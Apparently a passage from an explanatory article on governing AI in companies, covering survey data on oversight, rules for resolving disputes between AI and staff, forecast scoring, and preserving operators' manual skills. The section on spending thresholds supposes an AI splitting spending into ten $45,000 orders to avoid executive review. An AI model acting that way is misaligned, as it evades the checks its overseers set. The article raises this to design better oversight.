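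IBM (2026), which sells AI software and consulting, surveyed 1,667 executives responsible for AI in 20 industries, and 75% said that governance, risk or compliance delays AI-driven action. The figure doesn't distinguish unnecessary delays from checks that prevented accidents.

Unclear authority probably causes some of the delay. In the same survey, 73% had defined where human oversight is non-negotiable, but only 61% said that decision rights over AI are clear and consistently applied. At least 12% must therefore have defined where oversight is required without having clear, consistently applied decision rights. The problem looks more widespread in IBM's *Where AI breaks or breaks through*, in which seven in ten of 1,000 top executives reported unclear decision rights and accountability, and governance that can't keep up. Executives who run AI programs may rate their own rules more favorably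 than their colleagues do.

IBM also identified a group of AI leaders whose organizations report stronger results. Of these leaders, 96% said AI outputs can trigger actions autonomously, compared with 40% of the others. The leaders were also nearly four times as likely to say they could quickly pause or redirect AI without disrupting operations. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense that companies can give AI more freedom if they can stop it with little disruption.

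### Rules for settling a disagreement

Companies can agree on rules before a dispute starts, when nobody knows whom the rules will favor. Few common rules have strong evidence behind them.

| Rule | Support |
|---|---|
| Test a random share of overrides | Experiments at car parts retailers showed that this reveals whether overrides pay |
| Show people how their past decisions turned out | Zara's franchise managers followed its pricing tool more often after seeing last year's revenue, but this wasn't a randomized trial |
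| Require a written reason for an override | Indirect: in a loan experiment, overrides helped more when people had found a specific inconsistency |
| Order a third inspection | The repair example supports it, if the inspector's errors are independent |
| Require approval above a spending threshold | About half of the companies in Zapier's survey do this, which doesn't show that it works |
| Check the AI against sensors it doesn't use | CISA recommends it |

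Looking for evidence that neither side has used is usually the cheapest step. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses. In the refurbishment dispute, a technician with a handheld vibration meter might find within an hour that the installed sensor is faulty. If the disagreement remains, the company can pay for a third inspection by someone who hasn't read the first report.

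Spending thresholds don't account for losses that can result from not spending. If every order above $50,000 goes to an executive, the executive will review a $2 million refurbishment but not a decision to postpone it, which costs nothing today and risks a $10 million breakdown. The threshold should depend on the largest plausible loss from either choice. It should also apply to the total for related orders, because otherwise the AI could spend $450,000 in ten orders of $45,000 without review.

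A written reason for overriding the AI is most useful if it names a "broken leg", a specific fact that the AI didn't account for. But if only overrides require paperwork, busy staff may follow the AI to avoid the extra work. The company can reduce this risk by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where staff agreed with the AI.

To score both sides later, the company needs each side's estimate before it sees the other's. Suppose the AI puts the chance of failure within a year at 60% and the head of operations puts it at 10%. The Brier score, used earlier to test language models, can serve as a penalty:

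| Result | AI's penalty | Head of operations' penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The machine fails | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| The machine keeps running | 0.36 | 0.01 |

The result for one machine is very weak evidence of whose estimates are better. Over many disputes with these same estimates, the AI would have the lower average penalty if more than 35% of the machines failed, and the head of operations would if fewer did. Scoring also works only for machines that the company leaves running. After a refurbishment, a mechanic who doesn't know who predicted what can examine the old parts and estimate how long they would have lasted. This is less reliable than watching the machine run, but better than assuming that the work was necessary.

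These steps are too slow for an operator who has two minutes to decide whether a furnace is overheating. In closed-loop control, the operator should be able to override the AI immediately and explain later, as long as the fallback is safe.

### Keeping the skill to object

All these rules work only if someone on the staff can still recognize when the AI is wrong. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may miss safety problems that the AI misses. Lost skill is harder to reverse than the loss of effort in the model by Athey and colleagues, because an employee who has stopped trying can start again right away.

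How much this matters depends on what takes over when the AI is switched off. When Google's operators leave AI mode, conventional rules control the cooling. At Yokkaichi, the conventional controls never managed the two valves, so operators presumably have to control them manually. Operators also get less practice the better the AI works. If it runs 98% of the time, that leaves about 175 hours of manual control a year, or 35 hours for each of five crews, probably when something has already gone wrong.

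Plants can also lose skill through staff turnover, even if no individual operator forgets anything. An ENEOS Materials manager mentioned the retirement of experienced staff as one of the industry's problems, and AI can help fill the gap. But new operators who have never controlled the valves by hand won't have the old operators' feel for them. They may still learn from the AI, since staff at the plant say they pick up new techniques by watching it.

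Regular practice would be fairly cheap in a case like this. If the AI uses 40% less steam than manual control, operating the valves by hand on one day in 30 would reduce the average saving only slightly:

(29 × 40% + 1 × 0%) ÷ 30 ≈ 38.7%

If the plant randomly chose the days when staff run it manually, it would also get an up-to-date comparison between the AI and the staff. Where practicing manual control is too dangerous, operators could train on a simulator, possibly the one that engineers built to train the AI.

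The head of operations can do the equivalent by inspecting some machines and writing down a forecast before seeing the model's. This keeps them in practice and produces the independent estimates the company needs for scoring. If their forecasts get worse over the years, the company will find out before a $10 million decision depends on one.
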